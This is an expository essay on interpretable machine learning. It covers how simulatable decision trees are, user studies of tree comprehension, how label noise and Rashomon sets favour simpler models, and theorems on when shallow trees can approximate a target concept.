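Lipton calls the relevant property simulatability. In the strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton pointed out that for trees this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for a single prediction, because the number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of the path from the root to a leaf. Lipton also concluded that no type of model is interpretable in itself. A deep tree, for example, could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

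Kohler and colleagues measure the two versions separately, using the time a policy takes to compute one action and the size of the policy in bytes. Trees are faster than neural networks, but a network can be smaller than a tree. Kohler and colleagues also criticise researchers who only count nodes, since a tree uses just some of its nodes for any one decision. The maze theorem has the opposite problem, because it counts only the questions on a path and not all the questions in the tree.

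Limiting depth is still common practice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines a simulatable model as one that a person can reasonably inspect all at once, and enforces this for standard decision trees by capping their depth. A low cap works well because it also keeps the tree small. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, but a tree of depth 21 can have about two million. Depth is a reasonable proxy for size in small trees, but the maze trees are much larger.

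### What people manage to do with trees

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested both kinds of reading. They gave 69 computing students and researchers trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. The easiest task was to classify one animal, and the hardest was to discover an unusual property, such as a bird being unable to fly, which meant at least scanning the whole tree.

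When people classified a single animal, the depth of the relevant leaf mattered most. A deeper leaf significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons and the difficulty they reported in 16 of 18. It had no effect on accuracy, since people got nearly all of these questions right (97.6%). In the discovery task, they were right only 72.8% of the time, with data mining experts scoring 89% and students 64%.

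When people rated the difficulty of 11 whole trees, their ratings correlated much more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with depth (0.57). When comparing two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth 2 and the other of depth 4, people had no consistent preference. This is about the most direct test of the theorem's measure among these studies, and depth did poorly as a measure of the whole tree. But the trees had only 3 to 11 leaves, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying the results to much larger ones, though a tree with half a million leaves would probably not be easier to read.

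Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran a larger study focused on single decisions, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to work out a model's yes-or-no answer by hand, then say what the answer would be after a small change to the input. They analysed responses from the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

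| Model | Right answer | Right answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% |

On the changed input, people using the neural network, which had only three hidden units, did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. People did best with trees, but still got almost a quarter of the answers wrong.

Slack and colleagues also counted the basic operations needed to reach each answer. A path of five questions takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32. People's accuracy on trees fell as the count rose. The researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, though they saw this only with neural networks and couldn't tell whether the count or the type of model was the cause. At the same rate, 21 ordinary questions take 65 operations and 34 take 104. The maze tree for 100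 obstacles would then be manageable in two dimensions, borderline in three and hopeless in ten. These estimates leave out the extra arithmetic for oblique questions.

Studies of sequential decisions also find that trees help, though not everyone. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people rated a tree as more interpretable than a neural network and used it faster. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) tested 231 people and found that they predicted an agent's actions better with a tree than with a written description. But they preferred the text, and those with little background in computer science predicted better with one version of the text than with the tree. Some participants in the *EUCA* (2021) study thought even a tree with two features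 and two levels was unnecessary or too much like a program.

The least favorable result for trees comes from Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They surveyed 168 people who worked in education about models that predict whether a student will fail, and 168 who worked in real estate about models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box. Some of the black boxes came with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. People had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the feature that most influenced its predictions overall.

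Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task, and people rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Trees did worst on the second task. People tended to pick the feature at the root or at the end of a branch, even when the instructions indicated another. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third. Of the 88 who saw the black box with SHAP, 75 chose the same feature.

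There are good reasons to doubt that this shows black boxes are just as understandable. Everyone received a summary of which features mattered most, and the table of inputs marked the more important ones with darker rows, so naming the top feature was partly a test of reading the colours. Someone who works in a school can also guess, without looking at the model, that a student with poor first-year grades will fail. Bell and colleagues say that the second task confused some people, and that people can understand what a system does without knowing how it works. The study is good evidence that showing people a tree diagram doesn't guarantee that they will understand it, but much weaker evidence about whether they could check a decision by following the tree, which is where depth matters.

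### The case for depth

A person who checks one decision only has to read one path through the tree. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to verify that a computer calculated a client's risk score correctly. One participant in the *EUCA* study, looking at a tree for house prices, said that it only needed to mark where their own house was on the branches. These readers can ignore half a million other leaves, and a bound on the tree's depth is also a bound on the longest path they will have to read.

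The maze tree suits this purpose even better than its depth suggests. With 100 obstacles, the search tests $x$ up to nine times, but together the results only place $x$ on a line or between two neighbouring lines, and the same is true of $y$. We can therefore rewrite any path through a two-dimensional tree as a rule with at most seven conditions: a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, and up to three comparisons between corners. For the agent at $(2,-2)$, the rule is "if $x$ is between 1 and 3 and $y$ is between −3 and −1, go left". It leaves out the comparisons because they always have the same result there. In $d$ dimensions the limit is $2d + 2^d - 1$ conditions, which is 13 in three dimensions and 1,043 in ten, however many obstacles there are. For someone who only wants to check one move on a floor plan, the claim that the optimal policy is interpretable holds up well.

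But the random policy on the warehouse floor passes the same test. Each of its decisions is a rule like "if $x$ is 412 and $y$ is 77, go up", which is shorter and simpler than the maze rule. Checking single decisions doesn't show whether a policy follows a sensible plan or is a million arbitrary choices. It also doesn't show how the policy behaves as a whole. To find out whether the robot ever drives through the loading bay, a safety inspector would have to trace routes from every possible starting square, or trust a program to do it.

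## How noisy outcomes let simple models catch up

In the mazes of Mansour and colleagues, the best move depends only on where the agent is. What happens to people rarely depends only on the data a model is given. One borrower may default through bad luck while another with the same income, debts and payment history repays. Researchers call this randomness label noise. It limits how accurate any model can be and reduces the advantage a complex model can have over a simple one.

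### How noise narrows the gap

Suppose a model is wrong on a fraction $L$ of cases, and then each yes-or-no outcome flips with probability $r$, which is less than one half. The model is now wrong in two situations: it was wrong before and the outcome stayed the same, or it was right before and the outcome flipped. Its new error is

$$L(1-r) + (1-L)r = L(1-2r) + r.$$

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, build much of their theory on this formula. The table applies it to a complex model with 5% error and a simpler one with 10%.

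| Outcomes flipped | Error of complex model | Error of simple model | Gap in points | Data needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 4 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 3 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 32% | 34% | 2 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 41% | 42% | 1 | 25 times |

The last column is a rough calculation. Only the cases where two models disagree can show which is better. Noise doesn't change the number of such cases, but it makes each one less reliable, so the amount of data needed grows like $1/(1-2r)^2$.

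Every model's error changes by the same formula, so the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model is also multiplied by $1-2r$. This kind of noise never reverses the ranking of two models, so a complex model that was better on clean data is still better on noisy data, but by a smaller margin.

Which gap matters depends on where the noise comes from. If clerks mistype 30% of diagnoses, the patients' actual diseases don't change, and the simpler model still misjudges five more patients in every hundred than the more accurate one. If the noise comes from chance events, such as whether someone leaving prison finds a job, there is no cleaner record to compare against, and the two-point gap is the whole difference between the models. Semenova and colleagues discuss both kinds of noise and cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

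### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

When scores bunch together like this, many different models end up close to the best. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same murder. To define it precisely, let $H$ be a class of models, $\hat L(h)$ the fraction of training examples that model $h$ gets wrong, and $\theta$ a margin chosen in advance. The Rashomon set is

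$$\{\,h \in H : \hat L(h) \le \min_{g \in H} \hat L(g) + \theta\,\}.$$

The Rashomon ratio is the number of models in this set divided by the number in $H$. If the class is infinite, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts. The "true" Rashomon set uses the error on new cases instead of the training error. On the FICO credit data, for example, the best model that Rudin and colleagues tried was right 73.8% of the time. With a margin of two points, the neural network, logistic regression and the seven-leaf tree all count as good, but the random forest doesn't.

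Flipping outcomes at $r = 0.3$ reduces a five-point gap to two points, so a two-point margin now includes every model that was within five points of the best on clean data. The true Rashomon set can therefore grow but never shrink, as Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). It stays the same if no model was between two and five points behind the best.

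### Why a large set should contain simple models

The 2022 paper also contains the main argument for expecting simple models among the good ones. Think of models as points in a space, where two models are close together if they give similar outputs. A ball of radius $\delta$ around a model contains every model within distance $\delta$ of it. Suppose that

1. the Rashomon set of some complex class is large enough to contain several balls of radius $\delta$ that don't overlap, and
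2. every model in that set has a simple model within distance $\delta$.

Each ball then contains a simple model. These models are all different because the balls don't overlap, and they are all good because the balls lie inside the Rashomon set.

The theorem counts them. The $2\delta$-packing number of a set is the largest number of points one can choose in it so that every two are more than $2\delta$ apart. Semenova and colleagues assume that the loss is bounded and $K$-Lipschitz, which means that moving a model by a distance $t$ changes its loss by at most $Kt$. If every good complex model also has a simple one within $\delta$, the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as its $2\delta$-packing number. With high probability, these models also do nearly as well on new data as on the training data. (The balls really do have to fit inside the set. If only their centres do, a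 simple model can fall just outside, with a loss up to $K\delta$ beyond the margin.)

For a yes-or-no prediction, we can measure the distance between two models by the share of cases on which they disagree. Their error rates can't differ by more than that share. Suppose the best complex model is wrong 25% of the time, and we call a model good if its error rate is at most three points higher, or 28%. Suppose also that there are 40 complex models with error rates of at most 26%, and every two of them disagree on more than 4% of cases. If each has a shallow tree that disagrees with it on at most 2% of cases, these trees are all good and all different, so there are at least 40 good shallow trees.

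This result depends mostly on the second assumption. Applying it to the best complex model alone gives a shallow tree with an error of at most 27%, however small the Rashomon set is. A large set adds more simple models to choose from, which helps someone who also wants a model to be fair or to use particular features. But without the second assumption, even a very large set might contain no simple models.

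Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable. They argue that shallow trees approximate deeper ones well, especially deeper ones already tuned to avoid overfitting. They also point out that any boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, is equivalent to a single deeper tree. This equivalence gives the assumption little support, because the single tree is deep rather than shallow.

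The assumption fails for the lamp with ten switches, because every tree shallower than depth 10 is wrong half the time. If 30% of the outcomes flip, the depth-10 tree is wrong 30% of the time and the shallower trees are still wrong 50% of the time. The noise narrows the gap from 50 percentage points to 20 but doesn't close it.

Noise makes the assumption easier to satisfy. On clean data, a simple model that disagrees with a perfect one on 5% of cases loses five percentage points of accuracy. With 30% of outcomes flipped, it loses only two, so a rougher approximation is good enough.

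### What the measured ratios mean

Semenova and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't need the second assumption. It treats the simple models as random draws from the complex class, which they admit is artificial. If a fraction $p$ of the complex class is good, the chance that none of $N$ random draws is good is about $(1-p)^N$. With 100,000 simple models, the theorem's guarantee holds with probability at least 99% if at least 0.0053% of the complex class is good.

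The ratios in their experiments were far smaller. They ran five learning methods on 38 datasets and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth 7 for each split of the data. A tree counted as good if its error was within five points of the best result from any method. The ratios they describe as large were around $10^{-37}$ percent. At that rate, more than $10^{39}$ simple models would have to be drawn at random to be likely to include a good one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees of depth 4 with 20 features, which is far fewer than that.

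Most of this comes from how the ratio counts trees. A full tree of depth 7 has 128 leaves, and each leaf can hold either answer. For any given set of questions, only one of the $2^{128}$ ways to fill in the leaves gives every leaf the more common outcome among its training examples. One divided by $2^{128}$ is $2.9387 \times 10^{-37}$ percent, exactly the ratio reported for a credit card dataset. So essentially every tree in that sample was good, whatever questions it used, as long as its leaves were filled in this way. About three quarters of the trees were good on a dataset called Voting, and fewer than one in 250,000 were good at telling handwritten 4s from 9s.

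A ratio of $10^{-37}$ percent is therefore much more encouraging for simple models than it looks. But it can also have a trivial explanation. If each leaf predicts its majority outcome, the tree can't do worse on the training data than always predicting the more common outcome. Suppose 20% of customers default and the best model is wrong 16% of the time. Every such tree is then within five points of the best, including a tree with no splits that predicts everyone will repay.

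Five points is also a generous margin, about as large as many of the gaps that people argue over. Within that margin, whenever the ratio was large, all five methods had similar accuracy and did about as well on new data as in training. But the methods sometimes had similar accuracy even when the ratio was tiny, as with the handwritten digits. The paper's advice is to run several standard methods first and, if they score about the same, look for a simple model. That is sensible and takes little effort, although similar scores are only a hint that a simple model exists.

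### From noise to simpler models in four steps

The 2022 paper left open why Rashomon ratios would be large in so many real problems. A year later, Semenova and colleagues proposed a four-step explanation that starts with noise. The steps have different kinds of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Noise raises the variance of the loss | Proof for random flips and some other kinds of noise |
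| 2. Models generalize worse | Proof that an upper limit on the gap rises; measurements on four datasets |
| 3. The analyst chooses a simpler class | Description of good practice; simulation on four datasets |
| 4. The Rashomon ratio grows | Proof for full trees under assumptions; calculations on 19 datasets |

A model's loss on one case is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the variance of the loss is $L(1-L)$, where $L$ is the model's error rate. A model with 10% error has a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. If 20% of outcomes flip, its error becomes 26% and its variance $0.26 \times 0.74 = 0.1924$, more than twice as much. Noise raises the variance for any model that is better than guessing, because it pushes the error towards one half, where the variance is highest. Semenova and colleagues also prove that the variance rises when noise affects some groups more than others, and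 when two overlapping groups move closer together.

**Generalization.** A model generalizes badly if it does much worse on new cases than on its training examples. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $M$ the number of models in the true Rashomon set and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance among them. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, no model in the set has a true error that exceeds its training error by more than

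$$\frac{2}{3n}\ln\frac{M}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{M}{\varepsilon}}.$$

With 1,000 examples, a million good models and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, increasing the variance from 0.09 to 0.1924 raises this limit from 6.6 points to 9.2. The theorem doesn't prove that the actual gap grows, because the limit is only an upper bound. But when the researchers flipped more labels in four real datasets, the gap between training and held-out accuracy did widen for CART trees of a fixed depth.

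An analyst who notices this gap will probably try a more restricted class of models. To simulate this, the researchers chose the depth of CART trees by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. As they added noise, the best depth fell, and so did the best number of trees in a boosted model. The researchers did not observe real analysts, but this is standard practice and the prediction seems safe.

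Getting to a readable model is harder than getting to a simpler one. The paper counts a stronger penalty on complexity, a hard limit on size, and a switch to another type of model as ways to move to a simpler class. An analyst could respond to noise by using 50 boosted trees instead of 500, but that model would still be too complex for a person to read.

**The ratio.** The last step says that a larger share of the models in a simpler class are good. The proof compares full trees of different depths on yes-or-no features. It assumes that every leaf of a good tree is right on clearly more examples than it gets wrong, and that trees using only "bad" features are never good. It then counts every tree that asks about at least one useful feature, and whose leaves all follow the data, as a good tree. (The stated assumptions don't guarantee that all of these trees are good.) With ten features, of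 which one is useful, the count goes like this:

| Depth | All trees | Good trees | Rashomon ratio | Share of good trees if leaves always follow the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 12,960 | 234 | 1.8% | 29% |
| 3 | 849 million | 1.9 million | 0.23% | 58% |

The ratio is larger for shallow trees only because they have fewer leaves to fill in wrongly, and no sensible method would fill them in wrongly anyway. The last column shows the opposite pattern, because a deeper tree has more chances to split on the useful feature. So we learn little from the proof about whether a search among shallow trees is more likely to succeed.

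The assumption about leaves is also strict. In each leaf, correctly classified examples must outnumber misclassified ones by at least $\theta$ times the size of the whole dataset. If $\theta$ is 5%, a tree can have at most 20 leaves, which rules out full trees deeper than 4.

On 14 real datasets, the ratio fell as tree depth increased from 1 to 7. A similar ratio, which counts distinct sets of predictions instead of models, fell on six real datasets as linear models went from one feature to four. Linear models have no leaves to fill in, so the explanation above can't account for that result.

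### Noise without a change of class

Noise can increase the number of good models even when the analyst keeps the same model class. Semenova and colleagues took 12 datasets, flipped up to 25% of the labels, and listed all the good sparse trees of depth 4, repeating this 25 times at each noise level. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise.

The good trees also tended to disagree with one another more. The paper measures this disagreement by pattern diversity, the average share of cases on which two distinct sets of predictions from the Rashomon set differ. Diversity rose on most datasets but stayed about the same on two, including the FICO credit data, perhaps because those two were already noisy. The accompanying theorem shows only that an upper limit on diversity rises, and the researchers say they have no lower limit.

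Noise in the inputs can have a different effect. The 2022 paper studies two groups whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width, with a single cut-off between them as the model. The Rashomon set is large when the groups are far apart, because almost any cut-off in between works, and also when they nearly coincide, because all cut-offs are almost equally bad. It is smallest when the centres are about two standard deviations apart, where the best cut-off is wrong about 16% of the time. Semenova and colleagues checked this numerically and present it as a conjecture. If they are right, moving two well-separated groups closer together first shrinks the set and then enlarges it.

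### How much simpler the best model gets

Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (2024), turned the theory into a quantity. Many programs that search for small trees minimise the error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf. If a tree has $m$ leaves, then on noisy data the program minimises

$$L(1-2r) + r + \lambda m.$$

The $r$ in the middle is the same for every tree, so we can drop it. Dividing the rest by $1-2r$ gives

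$$L + \frac{\lambda}{1-2r}\,m.$$

Noise therefore has the same effect as a larger penalty per leaf on clean data. At $r = 0.3$, the equivalent penalty is 2.5 times as large. Suppose the penalty is one point of error per leaf, and adding a question would add one leaf and reduce the clean error by two points. The question is worth adding on clean data, but on the noisy data it reduces the error by only 0.8 points, which is less than the penalty, so the best tree leaves it out.

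The result applies to any class of models and any measure of complexity if the flips are uniform and the error is a simple count of mistakes. A companion theorem shows that the best model for noisy data is either as complex and accurate as before, or simpler and less accurate on the clean data. The simplification comes from the penalty, so this theorem predicts none when $\lambda$ is zero. For that case, Boner and colleagues show that noise weakens strong features faster than weak ones, which leaves more features about as useful as the best.

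Boner and colleagues tested the penalty formula on four datasets about reoffending and four about credit. As they flipped more of the training labels, up to 30%, the best trees had fewer leaves, roughly as the formula predicts, while accuracy on test data without the added flips stayed stable. These datasets needed only small trees to begin with, and they report that trees with 4 to 10 leaves matched black-box accuracy on all eight. Because the theorem concerns the average over all possible flips, they combined 250 noisy copies of each dataset. A single small noisy dataset may produce a different tree.

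### A good simple class is not always good enough

A high Rashomon ratio means only that a large share of the models in a class are about as good as the best model in that class. For the lamp with two switches, all trees with one question are equally bad, so the ratio is 100% even though the class is useless.

Real data show a milder form of this. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) tracked the training error and the ratio as they enlarged the class, using deeper trees for classification and higher-degree polynomials for predicting numbers. On all 52 datasets, the best model's error fell at first while the ratio stayed about the same or grew, then the error levelled off and the ratio fell. They suggest stopping where the ratio starts to fall. Stopping earlier leaves a higher training error, however high the ratio is.

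The four-step path addresses this in its third step, where the analyst moves to the simpler class only because it does better on held-out data. The simpler class has therefore already matched the complex one before the ratio is considered. That is a good answer for the data the analyst has. But in terms of the earlier equation, the simple class may win because the complex model has a large shortfall, which depends on the amount of data.

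With 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, the limit in the second step falls from 9.2 points to about 0.8, even at the higher noise level, so the analyst has much less reason to restrict the class. Noise shrinks the accuracy lost to that restriction by the factor $1-2r$, but does not remove it. A lender with a hundred million noisy records might well find that a complex model is one point better, and one point may be worth a lot of money.

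Boner and colleagues give a partial reply for decisions such as bail. They expect future data of this kind to resemble today's, and think the best current methods already predict two or three years ahead almost as well as possible. If so, waiting for a better method is pointless. But their view is a judgement about particular problems and doesn't follow from the theorems.

### What many good models mean for the reader

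When many models are equally good, which one gets reported is partly a matter of chance. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues measured how much each model relied on a feature by scrambling that feature's values. Scrambling the share of available credit that a person had used raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but made no difference to an additive model with about the same accuracy. Someone who saw only the additive model might conclude that this feature doesn't matter for predicting default.

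Three papers from 2026 deal with this abundance in different ways. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* uses the noise theory to explain why a slightly different sample can produce a model with a different structure, and concludes that researchers should measure this instability instead of trying to fix it. *REALITrees* treats the extra models as an obstacle for a learner that chooses which examples to have labelled. Its experiment tests whether the learner can still find the real pattern when between 5% and 45% of the labels are flipped in artificial data where only two of 20 features matter.

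Heile and colleagues are more optimistic and try to list the good trees, so that a user can pick one that is fair or fits what experts know. Their program, PRAXIS, finds nearly all the good trees in most tests. Its running time grows with the number of good trees rather than the number of possible trees.

### Noisy problems and nearly deterministic ones

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. It doesn't cover language or computer vision, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Very complex networks dominate both fields, but Rudin writes that they "haven't made a dent" on noisy problems.

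The distinction came partly from experience. From 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' trouble tickets and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could also read the simpler model and point out problems in the data.

Simple models can also do well without noisy outcomes. The maze theorem doesn't require noise, and the 2022 experiments found large Rashomon sets on some fairly clean datasets, including Voting. Noise is also not enough by itself. Predicting the next word of a text is noisy by Rudin's definition, because the same opening can continue in many ways, yet large networks do it far better than any model a person can read. This is consistent with Rudin's statement of the theory, which also requires that simple functions can represent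 the complex ones well enough, and no known readable model comes close to doing that for language.

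## Which targets a small tree can approximate

The argument from noise depends on a simple model lying close to every good complex one. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) studied when this is true of decision trees. They found only three possibilities, and in the best one, trees of one fixed depth can reach any level of accuracy.

### Three possibilities

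Bressan and colleagues start with a rule that answers yes or no for every input, which they call the target concept. It could be a neural network's output, for example. A tree tries to copy the target using only questions from some fixed class $H$, such as "is this feature above some threshold?" Inputs arrive according to a probability distribution, and the tree's error is the probability that it disagrees with the target. The definitions are:

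- The target is *approximable* by $H$ if, for every distribution and every error $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite tree has error at most $\varepsilon$.
- It is *interpretable* by $H$ if there is also a function $f(\varepsilon)$ that limits the depth needed. The same $f$ has to work for every distribution, but only once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and how small may depend on the distribution.
- It is *uniformly interpretable* by $H$ if one such function works for every distribution and every $\varepsilon$.

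"Interpretable" is a technical term here, and it sets no standard of readability. A target still qualifies if $f(0.01)$ is a billion.

The main theorem assumes that $H$ has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that questions in $H$ can split in every possible way. For straight cuts through a plane, this is three. Exactly one of the following is then true:

1. The target is not approximable.
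2. The target is approximable but not interpretable, so trees reach every accuracy but no function of $\varepsilon$ limits their depth for all distributions.
3. The target is uniformly interpretable at constant depth. A single number limits the depth for every distribution and every $\varepsilon$.

The theorem rules out targets in between, where each extra digit of accuracy takes a few more questions, because any depth limit that depends on $\varepsilon$ can be replaced by a constant. If the VC dimension of $H$ is infinite, Bressan and colleagues can prove only that the depth grows no faster than $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and they don't know whether a constant would do. Learning from examples, by contrast, does have an intermediate case. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) shows that, as the number of examples $n$ grows, the best achievable error can shrink exponentially, like $1/n$, or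 arbitrarily slowly.

Even when the depth stays constant, different accuracies may need different trees. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 2, ..., the target is "is $x$ equal to 0?", and the questions are "is $x$ between 1 and $n$?" for every $n$. One question is always enough, because we can choose $n$ so large that bigger numbers almost never occur. But each question leaves out the numbers above $n$, so a higher accuracy may need a larger $n$.

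Bressan and colleagues also extend the theorem from depth to other measures of complexity, such as the size of a logical circuit.

### A disk in the plane

Suppose the target is whether a point lies inside the disk of radius 1 around the origin. A tree with only vertical cuts cannot use a point's height, so it gives $(0,0)$ and $(0,2)$ the same answer, although only $(0,0)$ is in the disk. If each of these points appears half the time, every such tree is wrong half the time, so vertical cuts cannot approximate the disk.

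A tree can approximate the disk if it can make straight cuts in any direction. One way to approximate the disk is to store many labelled points and give each new point the label of the nearest stored one. The borders between the stored points' neighbourhoods are straight lines, so a tree with such cuts can represent this method exactly.

The required depth has no limit, though, because inputs can be concentrated near the edge of the disk. For example, the inputs could be 1,000 pairs of points spaced evenly around the edge, with one point of each pair just inside and the other just outside. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so if the points are close enough to the edge, each question separates at most two pairs. A tree with 1% error gets at most 20 of the 2,000 points wrong, so it must separate at least 980 pairs. That takes at least 490 questions and a depth of at least 9. With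 a million pairs, the depth must be at least 19, and it keeps growing as we add more pairs.

Now suppose that no input falls between radius 1 and radius 1.1. A regular octagon drawn around the disk fits inside this gap, so a tree of depth 8 can check the sides one after another and make no mistakes on any distribution with this gap. A gap of 0.01 requires 23 sides, and a gap of 0.001 requires 71. Bressan and colleagues describe the same result for balls in any number of dimensions, with a depth that depends on the dimension and the width of the gap.

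Mazes also show this difference. On an infinite grid, the policy that alternates between left and down in a chessboard pattern is approximable but not interpretable by straight cuts, while the maze theorem gives an optimal policy that one finite tree represents exactly.

When many inputs lie near the edge, the tree can leave some of them to another model. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) studies simple classifiers that pass difficult inputs to an accurate black box. A tree for the disk could send every input in a thin ring around the edge to the black box, which has the same effect as a gap. A wider ring allows a shallower tree, but more of the answers then come from the black box and can't be traced through the tree.

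### Why there is nothing in between

The proof depends on whether shallow trees can always do a little better than guessing. Specifically, for a fixed small amount $g$, called the edge, there must be a depth $d$ such that, under every distribution, some tree of depth $d$ has error at most $\frac{1}{2} - g$.

Suppose that for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth have error above $\frac{1}{2} - g$. Bressan and colleagues combine these distributions to rule out any proposed limit $f$ on the depth needed for a given error. They give the $n$th distribution weight $2^{-n}$, so a tree whose total error is at most $\varepsilon_n = 2^{-n}(\frac{1}{2} - g)$ must have error at most $\frac{1}{2} - g$ on that part. They choose the $n$th distribution so that this takes a depth greater than $f(\varepsilon_n)$. The limit therefore fails at arbitrarily small errors, and the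 target is not interpretable.

Suppose instead that such a depth does exist. A small example shows how predictors that are slightly better than chance can be combined into a perfect one. A lamp is on exactly when at least two of three switches are on. At least two switches always agree with the lamp, so a switch picked at random agrees with probability at least $2/3$. Therefore, under any distribution of switch positions, some single switch predicts the lamp at least two thirds of the time, an edge of $1/6$ over random guessing. A majority vote of the three switches is always right, and a tree of depth 3 can compute it.

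The general proof has to find the voters. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-player games, does this. Imagine that one player chooses an input, the other chooses a tree of depth $d$, and the second player wins if the tree is right. We know that for every random way of choosing inputs, some tree wins with probability at least $\frac{1}{2} + g$. The minimax theorem then gives one random way of choosing trees that wins with at least this probability on every input. (Strictly, this step applies to a finite set of inputs.)

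If we draw enough trees in this way, their majority vote is correct on every input in the set. By a standard estimate, with an edge of 0.1, 346 trees are enough for 1,000 inputs and 691 for a million. This number grows with the set, but because the VC dimension is finite, some fixed number $r$ also works for sets of any size. Attaching the $r$ trees one below another gives a single tree of depth at most $rd$ that computes the vote.

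To extend the result from finite sets to an arbitrary distribution, Bressan and colleagues choose a finite set of inputs on which every tree of depth $rd$ has nearly the same error as under the full distribution. A tree of this depth that makes no errors on the set then has error at most $\varepsilon$ under the full distribution. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a larger set, but the depth stays at $rd$.

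### How large the constant can be

The proof gives no convenient value for $r$, and one of the quantities it depends on can grow exponentially with the VC dimension of the trees. Bressan and colleagues do give an explicit limit that holds for any class of questions:

$$\text{depth} \le \frac{d}{2g^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The proof uses boosting, a method for combining models that are each only slightly better than chance. Each round replaces every leaf with a tree of depth $d$ that has an edge of at least $g$ on the inputs reaching that leaf, rebalanced so that yes and no are equally common. The round multiplies an upper bound on the error by at most $1 - 2g^2$. The table shows the resulting limits when each small tree is a single question.

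| Edge | 10% error | 1% error | 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13 | 32 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 196 | 311 |
| 0.05 | 322 | 783 | 1,243 |

An edge of 0.1 is a strong condition, since it means there is always a question that is right at least 60% of the time. Even so, the limit for 1% error is 196 questions on one path, and a full tree of that depth has about $10^{59}$ leaves. The limit can also be far higher than necessary. For the lamp with three switches, it is 71 questions, although three are enough.

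The constant is even less informative when there are only finitely many possible inputs. A large enough tree can copy any rule on a finite set, so even the question of who wins from a given Go position is uniformly interpretable. The theorem is informative when the set of inputs is infinite, but even then we still have to work out the constant before calling a target easy to read.

### Margins and shallow trees

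The gap around the disk made a shallow tree possible by separating the points labeled yes from those labeled no. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) asked how much separation an ordinary tree needs, since it can test only one feature at a time.

Their first example shows that the shape of the boundary matters as well as its simplicity. The answer is yes when $x + y > 0$, and the data lie in groups of four along the line $x + y = 0$, with two points just above it and two just below. An oblique tree can separate them with one question. Each cut on $x$ or $y$ splits the row of groups in two but leaves nearly every group whole, with two yes points and two no points. With $n$ points and $s$ nodes, an ordinary tree classifies at most a fraction $\frac{1}{2} + 4s/n$ of the points correctly. For 100 nodes and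 40,000 points, that is 51%. In the terms of Bressan and colleagues, the slanted half-plane is approximable but not interpretable by questions about single features.

Suppose that all $d$ features lie between −1 and 1, and that any two examples with different answers differ by at least $2r$ in some feature. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that an ordinary tree of depth at most $6d/r$ then fits the data perfectly, however many examples there are. The tree cuts every feature at regular intervals, narrow enough that two examples with different answers never share a cell. With ten features and $r = 0.1$, the depth limit is 600 questions. Using binary search to find each interval, as in the maze tree, would reduce this to about 40.

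The tree can still be enormous even when the data are as well separated as possible. For example, when the answer depends on whether an odd number of $d$ switches are on, a tree that is right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \gamma$ needs at least $\gamma 2^d$ nodes. For 30 switches and 60% accuracy, that is more than 100 million nodes.

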